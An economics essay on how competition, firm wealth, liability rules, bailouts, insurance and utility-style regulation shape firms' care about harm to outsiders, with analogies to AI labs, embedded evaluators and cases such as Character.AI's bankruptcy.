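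Competition can improve judgments when the people who rely on them also pay for them. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and they soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right. It can take much longer to find out whether a credit rating was right, because a corporate bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

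AI resembles the stock forecasts when a business buys a model to write code, because the business can check whether the code runs. It resembles the bond ratings when the buyer wants a favourable answer and someone else relies on that answer. For example, a company that uses a model to write safety reports for a regulator might prefer a provider whose model overlooks problems.

### When customers care about other people

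Some customers do mind harm to others, and will pay more for a product that does less of it. Competition can then reward care in the same way as it rewards good service. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, modelled two firms that can try to invent a cleaner product, such as a less polluting car. The firm with the opportunity succeeds with probability

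z = (Δ/κ) × (1 − γ^−δ)

Here Δ is the strength of competition, which ranges from 1/2 when the firms fully collude on price to 1 when they compete price down to cost. κ measures how expensive research is, γ is how many times cleaner the new product would be, and δ is how much customers care about pollution. If they don't care at all, δ is zero, which makes the bracket zero, so even the strongest competition doesn't produce a cleaner car.

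Suppose the new car would pollute half as much and customers would pay twice as much for it, so γ is 2 and δ is 1. With κ at 1, moving from collusion to full competition raises the chance of success from 25 to 50 percent. Because the firms compete harder on price, a cleaner car becomes more valuable as a way to escape that competition.

Total pollution still rises by about 43 percent in this example because lower prices lead people to buy more cars. When research is cheaper (κ = 0.55), the chance of success rises from 45 to 91 percent and total pollution falls by about 18 percent. Competition therefore helps outsiders only if customers care enough and firms can innovate cheaply enough to offset the extra output.

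Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction about innovation on 7,060 companies in the car sector across 25 countries. They compared how each company's clean and dirty patents changed between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012 with how environmental attitudes and competition changed in the countries where it sought patents. Companies exposed to greener attitudes shifted further towards clean patents, especially where competition was strong. Plausible increases in green attitudes and competition together had about the same effect as a 17 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide. The study measured patents rather than emissions, so it doesn't show whether total pollution fell.

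Competition may reduce harm even when customers don't demand it. *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) used five years of data on thousands of US industrial facilities. It found that each 100-point fall in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration with a 10,000-point scale, was associated with a fall of nearly 2 percent in a facility's toxic releases. By that estimate, a merger between two firms with 10 percent of a market each, which adds 200 points, would be associated with nearly 4 percent more toxic releases from a typical facility.

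Simon and Prince found signs that facilities both produced less and cleaned up more. If each facility produced less because others had taken some of its sales, part of the pollution would have moved elsewhere. They found no evidence that competition raised total pollution, which counts against the idea that competition generally makes firms behave worse. They also found no evidence that customers' dislike of pollution explained the result, so the result doesn't show that customers reward care. *Does Competition Prevent Industrial Pollution? (2017)* found that industrial pollution rises with concentration up to a point and then falls. A merger could therefore raise pollution in a fragmented industry and lower it in one that is already close to monopoly.

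Whether the comparison with cars holds for AI depends on who buys the models. Unlike a fraudster, a hospital or bank may fear for its reputation and so demand safeguards that protect the public, which would give competing providers a reason to build them.

### What a platform counts

Digital platforms connect groups of people who affect one another. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) how this shapes a platform's prices. A new cardholder makes a payment card more useful to shops, so the card company can charge shops more and use the money to attract cardholders. If each new cardholder is worth 3 to the shops, the company has reason to spend up to 3 to attract one. It therefore takes into account benefits that cardholders and shops would ignore when deciding whether to join.

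The same logic can lead a platform to count the harm its users do to each other. If one user's harassment drives another away, the platform loses the advertising money that user's attention brought in. Under the share rule, a larger platform counts more of this harm. But it has no such reason to count harm to people who never use it, and much of the political damage in the example of Mark's recommendation system falls on them.

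The best-known case in which weaker competition may have harmed a platform's own users is the loss of privacy on Facebook. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan argued that Facebook first used promises of privacy to win users from MySpace, which was then the larger network. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends, but the company retreated after protests. By 2014, when its main rivals had faded, Facebook was ready to target advertising using records of people's visits to other websites. Srinivasan treats this loss of privacy as the equivalent of a monopolist's price increase, since users gave Facebook data rather than money.

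The order of events suggests that market power let the company collect more data. But this is one company's history, and data for advertising was becoming more valuable over the same years, so a network facing competition might also have collected more. Competition would probably reduce tracking that users notice and dislike, but it would have less effect on tracking they never learn of.

Competition does even less to reward care when one person's data reveals something about another. Suppose Ann values her privacy at 1 and Ben values his at 12, and full knowledge of either person is worth 5 to a platform. Ann's messages reveal three quarters of what the platform wants to know about Ben. If she sells her data, the platform gains 5 + 3.75 = 8.75, Ann loses 1 in privacy, and Ben loses 9 without being paid. The three together are 1.25 worse off. Ben's remaining privacy is worth only 3 to him,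 so he would also accept less for his own data. A second platform might offer Ann a better price, but it would have no reason to pay Ben. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

The same thing can happen when someone gives a chatbot a colleague's emails. The colleague is not the customer and may not know the emails were shared.

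Toxic content can hurt users and still hold their attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that people don't necessarily benefit from the content that engages them most. A platform that removes toxic content may therefore lose users' time and advertising revenue to rivals that keep it. A monopolist would lose less to rivals, but its users might still log off sooner, so it too has a reason to leave the content up. The experiment was too short to measure whether a less toxic platform would keep its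 users longer over several years.

Some people use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this among college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram. Yet they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, stop using TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Under the usual measure of a product's value, which holds other people's use fixed, both platforms would appear beneficial.

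A new rival to TikTok doesn't help students who stay on it because leaving alone would mean missing out. It may even become a second network that everyone feels obliged to join. Breaking up TikTok would give users more owners to choose from, but they still couldn't all leave together. Something similar could happen with AI if students or job applicants feel they have to use a model because their competitors do. More providers would make the models cheaper, but it wouldn't be any easier to stop using them.

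### Safety along the AI supply chain

Many people use AI through another company's product, so the AI provider's direct customer is that company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the penalty or the damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

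Competition gives each agency an extra reason to pay. A safer chatbot lowers its costs, which lets it take business from the others. That is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, so agencies generally invest more than would maximize their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, a given cut in costs is worth more to one agency than to the industry as a whole by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

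where m is the number of agencies and γ here is how similar their services are, from 0 to 1. With five agencies and γ at one half, the factor is about 2.3. If accidents fall in proportion as safety data increases, so that twice the data means half the accidents, each agency then aims for about 53 percent more safety data than the industry would choose.

Adding competitors does not always make chatbots safer. With the same figures, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety data each aims for by about 17 percent, because each sells less and so gains less from every improvement. Competition for a fixed number of customers can therefore lead firms to spend more on safety than they would if they cooperated, but each firm has less reason to spend as the number of firms grows.

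The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through access fees. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the provider has enough bargaining power to get half the benefit, and doubling its safety data raises its contribution to safety by 41 percent. While the agencies are also investing, the provider then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. If it could get 80 percent of the benefit, it would collect 64 percent of the industry's profit-maximizing amount.

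A provider with more bargaining power, perhaps because it has fewer rivals, has more reason to make its model safe for its customers' purposes. If the provider falls short on safety, the agencies can make up the difference, within limits, with their own training. Within those limits, the shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the chatbots less safe.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, not catastrophes. Safety is profitable in the model only because accidents cost the agencies money. If an agency's chatbot helps someone defraud a stranger and nobody blames the agency, neither the agency nor the provider gains by preventing it. A fine would change that, because the agencies would want safer AI and the provider could charge more for it. The main model has only one provider, so it doesn't show how competition between AI providers would affect safety.

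### A race to the top?

Labs also compete for engineers, who may care about harm that customers ignore. Amodei argues that this helps drive a "Race to the Top", in which one lab adopts a responsible practice and others follow. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom.

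This kind of pressure requires more than one employer. An engineer who dislikes a monopolist's safety practices can't join a more careful rival, only stay or leave the field. But Amodei adds that the race to the top works best when the lab setting the example is in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up AI development. Shleifer's argument about profits also suggests that a lab's commercial success helps, since a lab struggling to survive has less money to spend on responsible practices.

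A recent test is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

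The practice spread from one leading lab to the other within about two months, as Amodei's theory predicts. But competition may not have been the cause, because the White House Accord was also calling for similar steps across the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded favourably to Amodei's wider proposal within days, which left very little time for recruits' preferences to have much effect. A practice that spread without a government request would be better evidence for the race to the top.

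Evaluators embedded in AI labs could make competition work better by revealing harm that customers and engineers can't see. Karpf doubts that they can do this without the force of law. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors. He also expects the evaluators to be either paid like the lab's own staff, with money from people invested in the lab, or paid so much less that they end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

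Evidence from car inspections and credit ratings suggests that if labs choose their own evaluators, and evaluators need access to do their work, a strict evaluator could lose its place to a lenient one. Adding evaluators would then weaken the checks. For car inspections, Barahona and colleagues suggest an alternative to monopoly in which each driver is assigned to a station and can switch only by trading places or paying a tax. An independent body could similarly assign evaluators to AI labs, so that an evaluator would gain nothing by going easy on the lab it inspects.

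## How assets, liability and rescue change a firm's care

Courts can make an AI provider pay for harm that its customers and engineers don't mind, but they can't collect more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it can cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm takes too little care, because a judgment larger than its assets costs it no more than a judgment equal to them.

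### Why poor firms skip precautions

Suppose a precaution costs 4 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent, and the accident would cause 200 of harm to outsiders. The precaution reduces expected harm from 20 to 10, so it is worth its cost to society. But a firm with assets of 50 can lose only 50. The precaution reduces its expected loss by 5 percent of that, or 2.5, so the firm doesn't take it. Only a firm with assets above 80 would save more than the precaution costs.

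If four firms with assets of 50 each merge, the merged firm has 200 and takes the precaution. Unlike the share rule, this argument for concentration covers harm to outsiders. But it supports having rich firms, regardless of how many there are. Google could pay for most accidents even if it competed with thirty other labs, while two firms with assets of 30 each would still skip the precaution after merging.

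A firm's care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the precaution, a firm that takes it owes nothing under negligence after an accident, so the precaution saves it twice as much as under strict liability.

| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Takes the precaution (cost 4)? |
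|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 3 | Under neither rule |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | Only under negligence |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | Under both |
| 200 or more | 10 | 20 | Under both |

A negligence rule lowers the threshold from 80 to 40, so the firm with assets of 50 takes care without any merger. But a court has to know what proper care is, and AI has few settled standards. A careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much risky work.

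Judgment-proof firms also start projects that they shouldn't. Suppose a project earns 8. Even with the precaution, which costs 4, the expected harm is 10, so the project isn't worth doing. Under strict liability, the firm with assets of 50 skips the precaution, expects to pay 5 and goes ahead for an expected profit of 3. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

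A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by moving risky work into a separate company with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small US corporations by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Liability can therefore push risky work towards firms with few assets to lose, whose behavior it influences least.

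### Collecting from Character.AI and Anthropic

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, and Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the court approves both sales at its hearing on 7 and 8 December, they will bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company's debts.

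The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to figures from the news site 404 Media cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company told the court that high costs, together with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash.

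What the families can recover depends on whom they sued and whether they have settled. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so a buyer would generally not have to pay for earlier harm. A family with an unsettled claim could try to collect from any applicable liability insurance the company has or from the sale proceeds. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid first, so the family might receive very little.

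Google could pay far more than Character.AI. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in 2024. In January 2026 all of them agreed to settle her case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* noted that the terms were not public. Anyone who sues Google now would have to show that it shares the responsibility.

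Google became connected to Character.AI through a 2024 deal in which it rehired the founders and dozens of employees and paid $2.7 billion, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Much of that money reportedly bought out Character.AI's investors, and Garcia sued weeks later. The money a company has when it takes a risk may therefore be gone by the time a court awards damages. Shavell suggests extending liability to richer parties connected with the firm, which reduces risk if they can control what the firm does.

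Anthropic had the money to pay a much larger claim. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. A court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement was larger than Anthropic's entire revenue for the first half of 2025, but investors had just put $13 billion into the company. At its run rate at the end of October 2026, the company would take in $1.5 billion of revenue in about a week.

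Even Anthropic could not have paid the maximum damages in full, though. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully copies, or $72 billion for 480,000 works.

The two cases differ in more than the defendants' wealth. Copyright law sets a minimum payment per work, and it was clear who had downloaded the books. Proving that a chatbot caused a death is much harder. Character.AI also responded to legal pressure even though it was losing money. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a costly step for an app popular with teenagers. A company that can't pay in full may still act to avoid more lawsuits or satisfy regulators.

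### When a firm expects a rescue

Size can also make a firm less careful, if the firm becomes so important that the government wouldn't let it fail. In the example, a firm with assets of 200 can pay for the whole accident. But if it expects others to bear 70 percent of its loss, it counts only 60 of that loss. Taking the precaution would then save it only 3, so it skips the precaution. A firm with assets of 2,000 and the same expectation also counts only 60.

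More generally, the firm counts a loss of (1 − b) × A, where b is the fraction of the loss that others bear and A is the firm's assets or the harm, whichever is smaller. If a merger raises A from 100 to 200 and b from 0 to 0.7, the loss the firm counts falls from 100 to 60. Economists call the resulting reduction in care moral hazard.

The effect of a rescue depends on whom the government protects. It can keep a company running and still wipe out the shareholders, who then have as much to lose as before. But lenders who expect the government to repay them charge the company less for taking risks.

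German banks offer some of the best evidence on moral hazard. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter, 2012) predicts which banks expected help from regional politics, which influenced bailouts but presumably not the banks' underlying risks. When the expected chance of a bailout rose by two standard deviations, a bank's probability of official distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

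The prospect of a rescue for one firm can also affect rivals that don't expect to be rescued. *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2011) studied banks across rich countries and found that government guarantees made the protected banks' competitors take more risk, probably because competition from subsidized banks reduced their profits. Among the protected banks, only government-owned ones took more risk. If the same happened in AI, a guarantee for the largest lab could make smaller labs take more risk.

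In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government backstop could help finance AI chips, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, replied that there would be no bailout because the country had at least five major frontier labs and others would replace one that failed. That argument would be weaker with only two labs. Even with five, the failure of a lab with purchase commitments as large as Anthropic's would hurt its suppliers, so they too would have a reason to ask for a rescue.

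An exemption from liability would weaken care even more than a rescue, because the firm would owe nothing, whereas in a rescue taxpayers pay only part of its legal bill. Richer firms would also lose their extra reason to take care, because a firm with assets of 200 would take as little of the harm into account as a firm with assets of 50. The leading labs reportedly asked the US government for such an exemption in 2026, and the Treasury Secretary reportedly refused in September.

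### The long argument over banks

Banks have limited assets and often expect to be rescued, so economists have long studied whether competition makes them reckless. US deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, but serious problems began in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributed them to growing competition. Laws that kept rivals out had made a bank's charter, or licence, valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. As competition reduced the charter's value, banks had less reason to be careful.

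Suppose a bank's owners have 10 units of their own money in it, and a risky strategy has an even chance of earning them 20 or bankrupting the bank. The expected gain is 10. If future profits are worth 20, the expected loss is half of 10 + 20, or 15, so the owners reject the strategy. If competition cuts the value of future profits to 5, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and they choose it. Depositors don't object, because the government insures their deposits, and in the period Keeley studied, the bank paid the same insurance rate however much risk it took.

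Keeley studied a panel of large US banks and measured the value of each bank's charter by the ratio of its assets' market value to their value in its accounts. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid less interest on large deposits that the government didn't insure, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. That fits the theory, but good management may also make a bank safer and more valuable, whether or not it has market power.

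John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued the opposite in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). Their reason was that a bank's borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a borrower can choose a project that pays 12 with 90 percent probability or one that pays 15 with 60 percent probability, and repays the bank only if the project succeeds. If competing banks ask for a repayment of 5, the safer project earns the borrower 6.3 on average and the riskier one 6. If a monopoly bank asks for 7, the safer project earns 4.5 and the riskier one 4.8. The borrower then chooses the riskier project, and the chance of default rises from 10 to 40 percent.

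A higher interest rate also gives the bank more income from the loans that are repaid, which can cover losses on the rest. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added this effect in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) and found that the risk of failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin, 2017) uses the fact that US states opened their markets to banks from other states at different times, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. A bank faced more new competition the closer it was to a state whose banks could now enter its market, so the paper used distance and the reform dates to predict the competitive pressure on each bank. More competition made banks riskier, reduced their profits and charter values, and led them to relax lending standards. Because the change in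 competition came from state decisions, the result supports Keeley's explanation much more strongly than a comparison of profitable and unprofitable banks does.

But the evidence from deregulation is mixed. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, in *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* (1998), found that loan losses fell sharply after states let banks open branches anywhere in the state. Opening a market lowers profits, but here it also let better banks grow at the expense of worse ones, and a bank with branches in many towns depended less on any one of them.

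Concentration is also a poor measure of how much competition banks face. In *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Banking crises were less common in countries with more concentrated banking systems, but also in countries with fewer legal restrictions on competition.

An AI lab's expected future profits are the equivalent of the value of a bank's charter. A lab with a secure, profitable position has more reason to avoid a ruinous accident than one that is running out of money, as Character.AI was. But a bank that makes bad loans usually loses its own money first, while an AI provider can do a lot of harm to outsiders and stay in business. The evidence from banks therefore applies best to accidents bad enough to threaten the lab's survival.

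Companies that build products on a provider's model are in a similar position to Boyd and De Nicoló's borrowers. If the provider charges them more, they earn less and have less to lose, so they may check the model's output less carefully. Many are small enough to be judgment-proof, even if the provider is rich.

### Insurance instead of mergers

A small firm can cover a large harm if the law makes it buy insurance. In the running example, if the insurer charges exactly the expected payout, the firm with assets of 50 pays 20 for full cover of 200 without the precaution and 10 with it. The precaution now saves the firm 10, the same amount it saves society, so the firm takes it without having to merge.

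The firm wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because three quarters of the premium would pay for the 150 of harm that it couldn't have paid for anyway. Cover therefore has to be compulsory for the firms that most need it.

The remedy also works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise the premium is the same whether or not the firm takes the precaution, so the firm saves nothing by taking it. Insurance can then make the firm less careful. A firm with assets of 100 took the precaution when its own money was at stake, but stops once an insurer will pay for everything. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concluded that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets.

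A minimum asset requirement of 80 would shut out the firm with assets of 50, even if its work were worth much more than the harm. That would leave fewer, richer firms, much as a merger would. Compulsory insurance can have the same effect if premiums are too high. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 200, full cover would cost 100 even with the precaution, and the firm has only 50. Shavell therefore found that the best requirement, for either assets or cover, may be less than the full harm.

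An insurer could inspect how an AI lab isolates its tests from the internet, but could less easily judge whether researchers take a warning sign seriously. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply some of that information. The cover available is still small compared with the possible claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over copyright claims alone.

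Nuclear power companies in the United States share the largest claims among themselves. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's owner must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a pool, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, even though the companies remain separate. But the act caps the industry's liability at that total, so the owners have no financial reason to consider harm beyond it.

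### Harms that no firm could pay for

Even a monopolist ignores nearly all the harm from a large enough disaster, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Insurance does little to change this, because insurers can't pay out more than they own either.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge companies for such disasters in advance. When a company causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, it would pay extra damages for the risk it took. Suppose a careless practice has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident with harm of 50 and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster with harm of 20,000. The expected harm from the disaster is 20, so a court could add 200 to the award for the smaller accident, because a 10 percent chance of paying 200 also costs the company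 20 on average.

The award then totals 250, which a firm with assets of 200 can't pay in full. Weil's proposal therefore favours rich firms or requires insurance. It also makes the court estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and it does nothing about a practice whose first accident is the disaster.

Shavell points to criminal penalties and direct safety regulation as ways to influence people who have too little money at stake. The threat of prison can deter an executive however few assets the company has. A rule that requires a precaution works on poor and rich firms alike if the regulator knows which precaution to require and can check that firms take it. But a firm that has followed the rule pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may still run projects that do more harm than good.

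## What regulated monopoly does, on the evidence of utilities

A regulator can order a company to take a precaution, but the company still has to pay for it. Competition makes that harder, because a company that raises its price to cover the cost loses customers to any rival that avoids the cost. Governments have long dealt with this problem in electricity by giving one company a monopoly, controlling its prices and letting it charge customers for required precautions. In the 1990s about half the US states opened their power plants to competition and the rest kept the old system, so economists can compare the two.

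### How the utility bargain works

A traditional electricity company has an exclusive territory that no rival may enter. In return, it must serve everyone who lives there, and a state commission sets its prices. The commission does this in a rate case, which Grinstein and Larkin (2020), in *Corporate Environmental Policy and Product Market Competition*, describe as a long and complex proceeding, usually several years after the last one. In simple notation, the company may collect

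revenue = O + W + k × B

O is operating costs such as fuel and wages, W is the year's wear on plant and equipment, B is what the plant and equipment are still worth (the rate base), and k is the rate of return the commission allows on B.

Suppose O is 50, W is 10, B is 200 and k is 10 percent. The company may collect 80, so if it sells 8 units, the price is 10. The commission then orders it to install a filter that costs 40 and lasts 20 years. In the first year, the filter adds 2 for wear and 4 for the return to what the company may collect, so the price rises to 10.75. If investors would have accepted a return of 8 percent, or 3.2, the company earns 0.8 more than it needed to satisfy them. A competitive company that can't charge more than 10 would lose 5.2 a year on the same filter.

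The bargain therefore keeps a careful company from losing business to less careful rivals, but it doesn't give the company any reason of its own to protect its neighbours. The commission has to value the harm and approve the cost, and companies can lobby or even bribe commissions. Prices also stay fixed between rate cases, so a company that hires extra safety staff pays for them itself until the next case.

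### Why utilities prefer equipment

Suppose better staff training, at 4 a year, would prevent the same harm as the filter. Training is cheaper, since the filter really costs 5.2 a year in wear and capital. But the company earns a return only on its rate base, which doesn't include training, so it prefers the filter.

*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) identified a bias in how regulated companies invest. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, a company uses more capital, relative to labour and fuel, than the cheapest mix would require. If the allowed return is lower, the bias reverses, and the company avoids even worthwhile equipment. The evidence for the bias is mixed. *Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2005) cites three studies from the 1970s that found it in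 US electricity and one that didn't.

### Which coal plants bought the expensive controls

Fowlie's study tested how the bargain affects pollution control. A federal programme to reduce smog required coal plants in 19 eastern states to hold permits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted in summer. By 2000, twelve of those states had passed laws to open electricity to competition and seven had decided not to. A plant could buy permits, make modest changes to its boiler, or install selective catalytic reduction, which removes up to 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides. Selective catalytic reduction cost about $70 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with about $12 for the boiler changes, but a plant that installed it needed far fewer permits.

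The 702 coal units in the programme had similar ages, sizes and estimated costs for each option in both groups of states, yet regulated companies installed the expensive system on a much larger share of their capacity. The final version, *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie 2010), confirmed that deregulated plants were less likely to choose capital-heavy controls. The 2005 draft estimated that if the system's capital cost rose by 1 percent, the chance that a plant would choose it fell by about 6 percent under regulation and 11 percent under competition. A simpler model gave 0.7 and 1.5 percent. The size of the response is therefore uncertain, but in both models competitive plants were about twice as sensitive to the cost.

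Commissions in all seven regulated states had let utilities recover the cost of such equipment from customers. Competitive plants had to recover it from the market price, and many of their owners had poor credit ratings, which made it harder to borrow for a project that could cost more than $50 million per unit.

This is good evidence that regulated monopoly makes companies more willing to pay for care. But it did not reduce total pollution because, as in the Pennsylvania market, cleaner plants freed up permits for plants elsewhere. Many of the plants in competitive markets were in the northeast, where smog was worse, so pollution ended up where it did more damage. The expensive system removes about 12 tons of emissions a day from an average unit, and according to a study that Fowlie cites, moving 11 tons a day from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death.

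### Less spending and less pollution

A company can also spend less on clean-up and pollute less. Grinstein and Larkin compared fossil-fuel plants in the 23 states that opened their markets with plants in states that didn't, before and after the change.

| Measure | Change in states that opened their markets, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Pollution from the average plant | −18% |
| Investment in pollution-reducing equipment | −55% |
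| All spending on pollution control | −35% |
| Units that rely on natural gas | +9% |
| Units that rely on petroleum | −8% |

Pollution fell because competition gave plants a reason to save fuel and switch to cheaper kinds. Natural gas happened to be both cheaper and cleaner than petroleum. But plants also bought cheaper, dirtier coal, and emissions rose at those that relied mainly on coal. As in Mansur's study of Pennsylvania and its neighbours, the effect on pollution depended on which fuel replaced which.

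Emissions from municipal utilities, which were largely exempt from the reforms, didn't change, so some other regional trend is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall was also no larger in states that let households choose their supplier, which suggests that demand for green electricity didn't cause it.

Competition can therefore reduce harm that comes from waste. An AI provider under pressure to cut costs has a reason to use less electricity for each answer. But keeping agents inside a test environment does not lower a provider's routine costs. Pollution equipment does not lower a power plant's routine costs either, and plants facing competition cut their investment in it by more than half.

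### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Safety at a nuclear plant can pay for itself, because an unsafe reactor may have to shut down. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing the sold reactors, before and after the sale, with those that utilities kept.

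Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they held up when the data were analyzed in several ways. Hausman also reports a 2012 estimate by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the same sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Generation rose mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down.

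Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown cost the new owners a lot of profit. Nuclear power costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce once the plant is built, and average market prices were $50 to $60 in early 2012, according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). At a price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down loses nearly $1 million a day. A utility whose prices covered its approved costs lost less from a shutdown.

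But high prices can also tempt an owner to keep an unsafe reactor running. Taylor and Wolak point out that Texas prices reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. Suppose the operators of the same reactor notice a fault that calls for a shutdown, but waiting three hours would get them through a price peak. Waiting earns about $9 million at $3,000, but only $120,000 at the ordinary price of $55. Suppose also that the worst accident would cost the owner everything it has, $5 billion. The owner then gains by waiting if the delay raises the risk of that accident by less than 0.18 percentage points at the peak price, or less than 0.0024 points at the ordinary price. A utility that recovers only its costs has almost nothing to gain by waiting at either price.

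Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and therefore assumed that it falls when minor events do. The explanation also depends on a strict safety regulator that can shut a plant down. Without one, an owner could keep earning while the plant became more dangerous. Hausman adds that an owner about to close a plant has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

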